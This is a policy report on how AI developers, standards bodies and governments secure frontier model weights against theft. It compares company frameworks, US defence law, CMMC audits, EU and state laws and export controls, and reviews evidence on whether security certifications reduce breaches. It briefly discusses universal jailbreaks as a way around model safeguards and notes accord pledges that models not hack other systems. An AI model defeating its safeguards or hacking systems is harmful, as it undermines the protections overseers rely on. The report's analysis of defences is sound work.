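| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" security standard, not tied to a RAND level | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the danger | A "critical capability level", such as strong help with cyberattacks |

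OpenAI's 2025 framework listed layered defences, tight limits on access and outside audits as examples of suitable security measures. If a model had Critical abilities, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate protections. An outsider could check whether an audit took place, but would struggle to tell which attackers the High standard should stop.

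Google DeepMind's framework is easier to compare with other standards because it uses RAND's levels. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with chemical or biological weapons, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. By RAND's definition, SL2 isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate or a malicious insider. A well-funded criminal group could therefore steal a model useful for making weapons, even from a developer that followed the recommendation.

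Both companies said their commitments could depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them too. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026, when it separated its own plans from its advice to the industry.

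### How Anthropic changed its commitments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was simpler. It required Anthropic to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a dangerous level of ability. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't meet that requirement. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

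That same version narrowed the list of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state operations that weren't aimed specifically at Anthropic. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The May change excluded all insiders under a state's control and all sophisticated insiders, including employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4, eight days later.

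Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is therefore weaker on this point than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates.

The record of past versions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. The weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests, than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal the model, so excluding them made little difference to the risk.

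The argument is reasonable if jailbreaks are easy to find, because an attacker then has little need to steal the weights. But it becomes weaker as safeguards improve. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. If that system helps Anthropic block most jailbreaks, attackers will have more reason to steal the weights. One employee could also give many people access by posting the weights online.

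Anthropic made a bigger change in the February 2026 rewrite, when it stopped promising a fixed set of controls for each future level of ability. It found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. For models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, though the details may change. For models that automate AI research, it plans ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work, which it would use AI to search for signs of threats. It does not promise a particular RAND level.

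Anthropic's advice to the industry is much stricter than its own ASL-3 standard. Once AI can automate research, the company wants every leading developer to show that even malicious employees with the greatest access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removed this kind of insider from the scope of ASL-3 in 2025. The two positions don't contradict each other, because they concern different levels of danger, but Anthropic would need much stronger security if its models could automate research soon.

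Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation plausibly explained the increase. In July 2026 it clarified that a steady or slowing pace wouldn't meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

Suppose AI doubles researchers' output while new advances become twice as hard to find. The overall pace of progress stays the same, so the second test isn't met. A rival that stole the model could still double its own researchers' output. Anthropic wants the test to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace isn't evidence of that. The model's value to a thief is a better trigger for protecting its weights.

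Anthropic now puts its more specific plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding. The goals have dates, so outsiders can at least notice a delay. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September because, it said, it needed the resources for another goal, "Leveling up across the board". But it finished the jailbreak work almost three months early.

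In November 2026 the company took the more expensive step of postponing its next leading model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. These sound similar to the SL5 draft's weight enclaves, although Anthropic hasn't claimed to meet that standard.

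Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. It still accepts that a delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than an ordinary company announcement would be, but it doesn't show how much safer the weights became.

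### Can companies write rules that they will have to pay for?

Engineers at AI companies know which rules would halt a training run, and their employers would bear the cost of those rules. An outside author who didn't know how accelerators exchange gradients might write such a rule, for example by requiring a firewall on every link. The SL5 draft avoids this mistake, and it makes its rules more workable by letting researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves that hold model weights.

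Companies may also persuade one another to improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes his claim that the other companies then take much more interest in the practice. thezvi thinks this can work, but worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to get hired. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think matching them would be enough. The approach is harder to apply to security, because candidates can't easily tell whether a company's model weights are safe.

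Critics of industry-written standards can point to the SL5 draft, under which the company decides which models the standard covers, sets its own limit on outbound data, chooses the detection thresholds for poisoned training data and has its own security staff approve the site. Each choice may need local knowledge, but together they would let a developer that wanted to save money adopt a weak version of the standard and still claim to follow it.

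The Task Force also says it wants to reach SL5 in a way that is "sensitive to competitive pressures". Thiergart advised outside researchers to work on what AI companies' security leads say they need. This is sensible advice for people building tools, because those security teams have to install them, but it is a riskier way to choose requirements, since a security lead may hesitate to ask for something their employer will resist. The Task Force doesn't appear to have published a voting rule or a list of rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether security leads held back in this way.

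The draft is strict, though. It bans internet connections, may make training across several sites impossible and could leave customers without access. If company advisers were trying to keep costs down, they had little success. But their employers risked little by helping, because nobody has to follow the draft. Companies' own commitments are better evidence of what they will accept. Anthropic's revisions to its commitments since 2024 have mostly replaced fixed security requirements with goals and arguments that the company itself judges.

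thezvi makes this objection most directly: Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides whether the argument is good. The company has added some checks. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can now request an outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers may disagree with Anthropic in public, but the policy doesn't let them order it to improve its security.

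Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode makes a related criticism, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. The SL5 draft was written mainly to cover models used this way. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had lost the company money or time, such as delaying a model release and supporting a Californian safety law. Those choices are evidence of good intentions, but they don't supply the binding provisions that Calvin says are missing.

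Some of the people who write standards could profit from strict rules. The named contributors to the SL5 draft include executives from Irregular, ZeroRISC and Tinfoil. Irregular tests the security of AI systems, ZeroRISC develops secure chips, and Tinfoil sells AI services based on confidential computing. Their expertise is relevant, and nothing suggests that they misused their position. Still, a company that sells a security technology has a reason to want it included in a standard, even if a cheaper measure would work as well.

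The Open Compute Project is better balanced in one respect, because buyers and suppliers can argue from opposite sides and each knows enough to challenge the other. Google and Microsoft, for example, buy huge numbers of servers, so they benefit when firmware makers have to submit to outside reviews. The SL5 Task Force has some of this tension among developers, chip suppliers and data centre operators, but no participant clearly represents the people whom a stolen model might harm.

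One remedy is for company engineers to describe which measures are feasible and what they cost, while an outside body decides which attackers to defend against, which models to cover and when stronger rules apply. RAND did something similar in 2024, when it consulted senior staff at AI companies but wrote the security levels itself.

Anthropic partly agrees. It says the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust.

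## When do the standards become binding, and who checks compliance?

A company can relax a security policy it wrote itself, but it loses that freedom when a body with power over it, such as a customer, legislature, licensing office, insurer or court, adopts an outside standard. The most ambitious US attempt to make AI security standards binding depends on military purchasing, and in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended part of the scheme behind that attempt.

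### How a voluntary text gains force

NIST's documents usually become binding through government purchasing. An agency cites a publication in a contract clause, and the company that signs must follow it and often must pass the clause on to its subcontractors. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that, over more than a decade, NIST's security publications have become part of regulatory expectations. It suggests the same could happen to SP 800-239, which is voluntary for private companies.

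A legislature can name a standard in a law, but it more often leaves the detail to a regulator or a code. An export office can make security a condition of a licence. Such conditions give the United States some influence over data centres abroad, because American companies design the leading accelerators.

Private contracts can also make standards binding, without a government. A developer that rents a data centre can require the operator to hold a certificate. An insurer can ask which controls an applicant uses before setting a price, and may refuse to pay after a breach if the answers were false. However, insurers base their prices on past losses, and there are almost no known thefts of leading models.

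Courts usually get involved after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, they ask whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what reasonable care requires. Following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, a court held a tug owner liable because his boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs lacked them. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies more certainty by providing a defence against some claims over stolen personal data if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 27001 or NIST SP 800-53.

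RAND's 262 controls for SL3 could gain legal weight in this way even if no agency adopted them. But someone harmed by a stolen model would have to show that the harm came from the stolen copy and that reasonable security would have prevented the theft. That would be hard to prove if the developer never noticed the theft.

### What Congress told the Pentagon to write

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the department acquires. The Secretary must also amend the defence purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework.

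The framework must cover insiders, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reports. This scope is closer to the SL5 draft's than to SP 800-239's. The things to protect under Section 1513 include model weights, source code, training data, and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop a system. Section 1513 applies to any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system for the department, so a company that only rents out the data centre would have duties too.

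Requirements must be proportional to the danger if someone stole or altered the system. The strictest tier must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for systems that handle such things as intelligence, military command and classified information. The Secretary must draw on NIST's publications as far as feasible and build on existing Pentagon schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

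The law applies only to AI that the department acquires. If a developer sold the Pentagon one model and kept a more capable one for its own research, the second would probably fall outside the framework. The SL5 Task Force expects the most valuable models to be used for such internal research. A developer could also decline to sell to the Pentagon, although few large ones may want to.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the Pentagon buys enough to set de facto standards for the rest of the market. This is plausible for model weights, because a developer that sells the same model to the military and the public gains little by protecting only the military copy.

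Section 1513 also requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits of each set of requirements against how much they would slow AI development and deployment, and to consider the effect on US technological leadership. Developers could use this provision to oppose an air gap or a ban on interactive coding near the weights. Supporters of strict security could reply that the country also loses its lead when a model is stolen. Congress didn't say how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, so the result will depend heavily on who does the analysis.

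The law sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026, and the department doesn't appear to have published the framework yet. CMMC, by comparison, began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the department finalised it only in autumn 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. If the AI framework took as long, it would arrive around the end of 2031.

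Section 1512 of the same act requires a security policy for the AI systems the department itself uses, and section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance could help a developer that has no Pentagon contract, but the report does not describe it as compulsory.

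More recent steps emphasise speed more. In May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a framework for rapidly deploying AI models on the department's platforms and a programme for reporting AI incidents. In October, a senior Pentagon official ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud companies get permission to work on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will consider whether several parts of the department could share one security approval. That could spare suppliers from repeating the same assessment, but a mistake in the shared approval would affect every user.

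### The suspended audits

CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking its contractors, has three levels. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains who was supposed to check compliance at each level.

| CMMC level | What the contractor handles | Planned check | Check since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | Yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements | Unchanged |
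| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | Self-assessment for some contracts, an accredited outside assessor for others | Self-assessment every three years against the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 |
| 3 | Some of the more sensitive unclassified information | Assessment by a government centre | Suspended |

Phase I, which began in November 2025, introduced the self-assessments. Phase II would have expanded the outside assessments from 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended it on 13 July 2026. Its release, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" and announces a 60-day review. In the meantime, the department relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments.

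Contractors must still protect the information, because a separate contract clause requires it. On 3 September, a purchasing memo made the suspension binding on the department's contracting officers, who must remove outside assessments from existing and new contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. Phase II was still on hold when small contractors testified in Congress on 18 November.

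Outside audits don't appear to have been the main expense. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* quotes government estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. Self-assessment therefore costs about two-thirds as much, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Much of the money presumably goes on preparation and on installing the controls, which the contract clause requires anyway.

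These sums would hardly matter to a leading AI developer, but they could matter to the small, distant suppliers that would also be checked under the SL5 draft. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, one five-person firm was quoted just under $200,000 for preparing for an assessment, paying the assessor and fixing any problems found. Firms like this may stop taking work that requires an assessment, leaving the developer with fewer suppliers.

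Witnesses at the November hearing blamed part of the cost on unclear labels. When officials mark too much information as sensitive, a company has to secure whole systems to protect a few documents. AI developers could face the same problem with model weights. Whoever writes the framework under section 1513 will have to specify which versions of a model it covers. Including every checkpoint of every model would be very expensive, but including only the finished file would leave out copies that are nearly as valuable.

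The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that compliance isn't the same as security, because an assessment describes only one moment. This supports continuous monitoring more than it supports dropping the auditor, since a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness and no outsider who might notice an error.

Some contractors will need certificates even if the government doesn't enforce the requirement, because their customers' contracts demand them. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm that carries out these assessments, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Another 39.5% hadn't decided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin profits from certification, so its survey may attract companies that value it.

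### An executive order against licensing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promotes the use of AI in cyber defence. The Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the order explicitly rejects the idea that security requires a new licensing regime for AI development. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a June order, apparently the same one, set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release.

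Under a licensing regime, a developer would need permission before it trained or released a model, and the government could refuse until the weights were secure. This would be the most direct way to make a standard binding, because it would also apply to developers that sell nothing to the government.

Standards can still become binding in other ways. An executive order can't cancel section 1513, which Congress enacted, and it doesn't stop agencies from putting security terms in their contracts. Congress could also pass a licensing law later. For now, a US developer that avoids defence work faces no general federal requirement to protect its weights at a particular level.

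### Laws on AI developers

The European Union imposes the most specific legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

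A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can show that it meets this duty. Each company that signs the safety and security chapter sets a "security goal" that names the attackers the company intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. An earlier draft used RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version names no level. Two companies could therefore mean quite different things by protection against insiders. Anthropic, for example, signed the code, and its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders.

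The code's appendix lists specific security measures. Developers should keep a register of every device and place where unreleased weights are stored, so that checkpoints aren't forgotten. They should also encrypt stored weights, use confidential computing while the weights are in use, limit who can reach them, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and bring in outside security reviewers. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It can also skip the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

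The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it issued requests for information that month. It can fine a company that gives a false answer. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model through its software interface or other technical means, including its source code. Such an evaluation mainly tests what the model does, and is less useful for finding out whether two people really have to approve a copy of the weights.

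California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how they take account of national and international standards. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

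A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 by describing fairly weak security and then providing it. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A theft that nobody has yet exploited may not qualify, although a warning would help other developers most at that stage.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits from 2028. If auditors check a developer against a framework it wrote itself, they can find commitments it failed to keep, but not judge whether those commitments were strong enough.

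Congress may eventually set a common minimum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override only less strict state laws. The bill would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models.

### Laws on data centres

Other laws apply to data centres regardless of what they compute. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies that offer data centre or cloud services to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but many were late, and the Commission formally warned 19 of them in May 2025.

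NIS2 doesn't treat a data centre as a data centre service if a company runs it only for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in such a data centre might therefore fall outside these rules unless another part of its business brings it under them.

As introduced in November 2025, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres with an electrical capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Large AI training sites use far more than that. The bill would bring them under a regulator and require them to report incidents, but it has no special rules for model weights.

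China's graded protection scheme sorts computer systems into five levels by the harm that would follow if someone damaged them. Operators register systems from the second level upwards with the police, and from the third level, a licensed assessor normally has to test the system every year. The scheme combines a legal duty with regular outside checks, which none of the US laws yet does for AI data centres. Like NIST's baselines, its levels are based on the harm from a failure rather than on which attackers a system can stop, so the third level isn't equivalent to RAND's SL3.

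### Security as a condition for buying chips

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to make security a condition of access to American accelerators. Its AI diffusion rule would have controlled exports of advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Companies could have obtained a general authorisation to supply their own data centres abroad if they met requirements on cybersecurity, physical security, staff and suppliers. The rule drew on the US government's high-level FedRAMP requirements for cloud services.

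The rule would thus have applied an American purchasing standard to private buildings in other countries. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It argued that the rule would hold back innovation and damage relations with countries placed in a lower tier.

No single framework replaced it, and the government went back to individual licences and separate agreements with other countries. In December 2025, it agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 accelerators to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, officials had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had been shipped. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

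These newer controls mostly concern who may use the chips. A licence can still contain security conditions, but the government generally keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders can't compare those conditions with a standard. NVIDIA has also announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. That helps detect smuggling but not the theft of model weights, which can be copied without moving the chips.

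### Who checks, and who pays?

All these routes need some form of conformity assessment, a check that a company meets the requirements.

| Form | What the checker examines | Who pays | What happens after a false or failed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company compares its own systems with a list and signs a statement | The company | Possible fraud claims, fines or loss of a contract |
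| Accredited auditor | Documents, interviews and samples of the systems in an agreed scope | Usually the company, which also chooses the auditor | No certificate; a careless auditor can lose its accreditation |
| Government inspection | Whatever the law or contract lets officials see | Usually the public for the inspectors, and the company for preparation and repairs | Loss of permission, a fine or loss of a contract |

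Self-attestation is the cheapest way to check compliance and the easiest to introduce, but it depends on companies' fear of being caught. In US government contracts, that fear comes largely from the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. In November 2026, two related aerospace contractors agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed the government while failing to meet security requirements, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The allegations included missing security plans and inaccurate self-assessments, and the government didn't have to point to a breach.

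The case shows that a signature can have consequences. But the alleged failures began in January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. A fine imposed years later may deter other companies, but it can't undo the theft of model weights. The act also doesn't apply to developers that make no claims for government money.

An accredited auditor can find problems earlier and has no stake in the developer's products, but does have a reason to keep the developer happy as a client. There may also be too few auditors. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that defence suppliers complained of long waits even before Phase II began. Auditors of AI data centres would need rarer skills, such as knowing how accelerators isolate memory. The audit also creates a security risk, because the developer has to show an outsider how it guards its weights.

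Government inspectors can have security clearances and check a site against secret intelligence about attackers, and they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But according to the survey that Geller reported, the US government can't verify what AI developers tell it. It would also have to compete with those developers for staff. Politics can also change the arrangement suddenly, as contractors who had already paid for CMMC certificates learned in July.

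CMMC's original design, which matched the type of check to the sensitivity of the information, is still a sensible model for AI. A company could attest to the ordinary measures in SL1 and SL2, and an accredited auditor could check the 262 controls for SL3. SL4 and SL5 would need government inspectors, because only they are likely to know what the strongest attackers can do. Few sites would be at those levels, so the shortage of inspectors would be less serious than it would be for thousands of defence suppliers.

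### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary. Each company promises to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee.

The companies have a lot of freedom in how they do this. The accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so a company that intended only modest protection could pass. An audit against RAND's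 SL3 controls would be stricter, because the developer wouldn't have written the requirements.

The four promises mainly concern how models behave. The companies agree to monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. None of the promises mentions protecting model weights from theft. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which run many of the data centres that AI developers use, haven't signed.

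The accord could still lead to firmer commitments. The companies agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and the text acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They could start by choosing an existing set of controls for model weights and asking their auditors to check compliance with it. Even without a new law, a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have passed such an audit would risk legal action, since US consumer protection law prohibits deceptive statements.

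## Do security standards reduce breaches in other industries?

Requiring AI developers to follow a security standard makes sense only if it reduces the risk of theft or sabotage. No standard for AI infrastructure is old enough for anyone to have measured whether it does, so the evidence comes from small businesses, shops, hospitals and power companies. There is fairly good evidence that basic security measures stop many ordinary attacks. Certificates are less reliable, because assessors miss serious flaws and a company can follow every rule and still be vulnerable. Hardly any of the research covers attacks by states.

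### Why the effect is hard to measure

Companies often keep breaches secret. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), a study of US companies' reports on their internal controls, cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is three to 30 times the reported number. Its records for 2005 to 2016 include 213 breaches at companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or NASDAQ. By those estimates, the real total was between about 640 and 6,400. Standards can also distort the count. A company that installs the monitoring a standard requires will discover intrusions it would previously have missed, and so may look less secure.

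Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, and they might have had fewer breaches even without it. Companies with valuable data also have more reason to get certified, but they attract more attackers, which can make certification look less effective than it is.

Attackers also adapt to defences. If most companies fix known software flaws promptly, criminals may switch to tricking employees, so a control that worked well in an early study may be less effective later. Criminals may also move on to companies without the control. Certified companies then look safer than uncertified ones even if the total number of breaches hasn't fallen. A state that wants a capable AI model might target whichever developer protects its weights least.

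Serious breaches are also rare, so a study needs many companies to measure a standard's effect. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious breach each year and a standard halves that rate. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified companies for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so nobody is likely to have such statistics for the SL5 draft or RAND's SL3 controls.

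### Five basic controls in Britain

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, has been evaluated more than most schemes. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside assessor also tests its systems. According to the UK government, organisations received 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025.

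*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined what the five controls should be able to stop. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from 10,488 recorded in a public database over two years. They studied the systems of four small or medium-sized firms, including a web developer and a hotel business, and found that 137 of the vulnerabilities affected at least one. They judged that the controls would fully deal with 95 of the 137, partly deal with 40 and do nothing about two. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have to wait for a supplier to release a fix.

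The British government has made this result sound stronger than it is. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned, says the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. It cites an earlier report on the same research, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* by Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015). The 99% apparently includes partial mitigation. In the later article, the controls at least partly mitigated 135 of 137 vulnerabilities, but fully mitigated only 69%. The 99% is also a share of vulnerabilities, not of attacks, and an intruder may need only one. Such and colleagues assumed that firms apply the controls almost perfectly, and left out insiders, deceptive messages and advanced targeted attacks.

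In a newer study, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) obtained 50 incident reports from a company that manages security for others, 45 of them detailed enough to use. For each incident, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that combined to cause the breach, and marked where a control could have stopped the attack. The five Cyber Essentials controls alone would have been enough in 25 cases at the earliest point in the attack, but in only 17 over the whole first phase. The other 28 also needed measures such as staff training or monitoring.

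The results depend heavily on how the attacker got in. In the case-by-case results, the five controls alone would have stopped 12 of the 13 attacks on software vulnerabilities at the earliest point, but only one of the 15 phishing attacks, which use deceptive messages to trick employees. An AI developer that relied on similar controls would be much better protected against attacks that exploit a flaw in its web server than against phishing emails to its engineers.

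Badva and colleagues studied only attacks that had succeeded against one company's clients, so their sample can't show how many attacks the controls had already prevented. They also chose the control that would have stopped each attack after learning how it unfolded, which is easier than having the right control in place beforehand.

Neither study compared breaches at certified and uncertified organisations. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but they didn't compare breaches either, reasoning that attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. Instead they asked about confidence and behaviour. Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security,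 which the evaluators took as a sign of overconfidence. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

### What the insurance figures can show

Insurance claims come closest to measuring outcomes. DSIT reports that in 2022, organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later said certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim, a figure that comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. A UK minister said in October 2024 that the government could now "prove" the scheme works, and a 2026 government press release repeated the 92% figure as a result for the previous year.

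These conclusions go further than the data support, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Suppose a group of uncertified organisations makes 100 claims and an equally large certified group makes eight. If the certified group would have made only 50 claims without the scheme because its members are more careful, the scheme would have prevented 42 of those 50, or 84%. The certified group would have had to make about a twelfth as many claims without the scheme for caution to explain the whole difference. This selection effect may also be weaker here than in a purely voluntary scheme, since 35% of certificate holders told DSIT's evaluators that they first got certified mainly because of a government contract.

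Other explanations are harder to rule out. A small firm may forget that it has free insurance, or deal with a minor incident without making a claim. The government doesn't appear to have published the number of policies and claims behind either percentage, or to have adjusted for organisations' size and industry. Claims data also leave out thefts that nobody noticed.

These studies are most relevant to RAND's SL1 and SL2, which largely recommend similar good practice against similar attackers. They give AI developers a good reason to apply basic security measures to all their systems, not just the servers that hold weights. They can't support a claim to SL4, because the scheme isn't designed for advanced, targeted attacks. *Mind the security gap* (Cooper, 2023) also notes that high-profile compromises have occurred at British organisations despite the scheme.

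### International certificates and US hospitals

There is much less evidence about ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate that customers of AI companies are more likely to ask for. No published study appears to compare breaches at certified and uncertified companies while accounting for other differences between companies that seek certification and those that don't.

DSIT's survey provides indirect evidence. Of the 53 respondents that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls. The respondents assessed themselves, and with so few of them, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 55%. Those that lacked some controls weren't necessarily violating ISO/IEC 27001, which lets organisations choose controls according to their own risks. Still, a developer can't assume that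 a supplier with this certificate installs security updates promptly.

An insurer could run a better study by comparing companies' claims before and after certification with those of similar companies that got certified later. This would remove much of the bias from careful companies getting certified first, but it would still miss undetected theft.

Researchers have studied the link between compliance and breaches more directly in US hospitals, which federal law requires to protect patient records. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a paper on laws that make companies disclose breaches, cites a 2013 study by Kwon and Johnson that used data from 243 hospitals. Their statistical model allowed for effects in both directions, because compliance may prevent breaches and a breach may change how compliant a hospital is. Better compliance was associated with better data protection at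 hospitals with less mature security operations, but it made no detectable difference to breaches at more mature hospitals.

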